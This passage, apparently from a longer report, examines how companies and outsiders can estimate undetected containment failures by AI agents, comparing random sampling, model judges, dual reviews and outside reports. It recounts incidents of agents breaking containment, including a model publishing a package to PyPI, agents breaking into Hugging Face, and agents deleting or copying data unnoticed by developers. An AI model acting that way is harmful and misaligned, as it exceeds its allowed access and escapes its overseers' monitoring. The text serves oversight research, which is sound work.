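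They cite other evidence that judges can be too lenient, including a 2025 paper by Jain and colleagues in which language models recognised fewer than a quarter of bad answers. They also cite two 2026 papers on correcting model judges, by Chen and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues. They expect to need about 200 hand-labelled examples to calibrate their own judge. That may be enough for an ordering agent that often goes wrong, but 200 random runs of a coding agent would probably include no containment failures, and so would give no estimate of d.

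### What victims and auditors find

Every method so far works only on runs that the company knows to include. Outsiders can find failures in runs it left out or never logged. The Office of Rep. Casar sent Anthropic a letter asking which dates, models and kinds of evaluation its 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could say that its three incidents were the only ones. These were good questions, because the 141,006 runs did not include the one with the fourth incident.

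An outside tip in April 2026 exposed another gap. According to The Next Web, a few of Anthropic's contractors had used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The gap had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the gap the same day. The case involved people rather than agents, but it shows that a company can respond quickly to a problem its own monitoring missed.

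A company can use outside reports as a second list and count how many of those failures it had already caught. Outsiders noticed two of the 2026 attacks during or soon after the events. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package, and Hugging Face discovered the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Neither developer had recognised what its own model was doing. Catching zero out of two is still compatible with a detection rate of up to 78%. The list is also biased against the developers, because a failure they stop early never reaches an outsider.

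A lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, since the victims Anthropic contacted in July had noticed nothing. If outsiders notice and report one failure in ten, there is still a 5% chance that 28 failures would produce no reports. Outsiders are also more likely to notice an agent that deletes data than one that copies it.

Auditors can look for less noticeable failures, but only if they can choose which records to read. An auditor who reads only the transcripts a company selects will miss whatever the company left out. Even preparing for an audit can reveal a missing set of runs, as it did with Anthropic's fourth incident.

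The table compares the methods, with limits that are rough guides.

| Method | What has to be true | Main cost | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of unflagged runs | Readers recognise the failures they see | Reading the sample | When misses are rarer than about 1 in 3,300, if staff read 10,000 runs |
| Weighted sample | Scores or other signals point to most of the misses, and every run has some chance of selection | The same reading, plus a record of each run's chance | At the same 1 in 3,300 within any group from which staff read 10,000 runs |
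| Two independent reviews | The reviewers have different blind spots, and somebody confirms each find | Two full reviews | When there are fewer than about 20 failures, because the overlap is too small |
| Correcting a model judge | The company knows the judge's error rates on this kind of traffic | Labelling harmful and harmless runs by hand | When failures are much rarer than false alarms, unless people check every flag |
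| Outside discoveries | Outsiders notice failures and report them | Handling reports and giving auditors access | With only a few reports, which can prove that misses exist but not how many |
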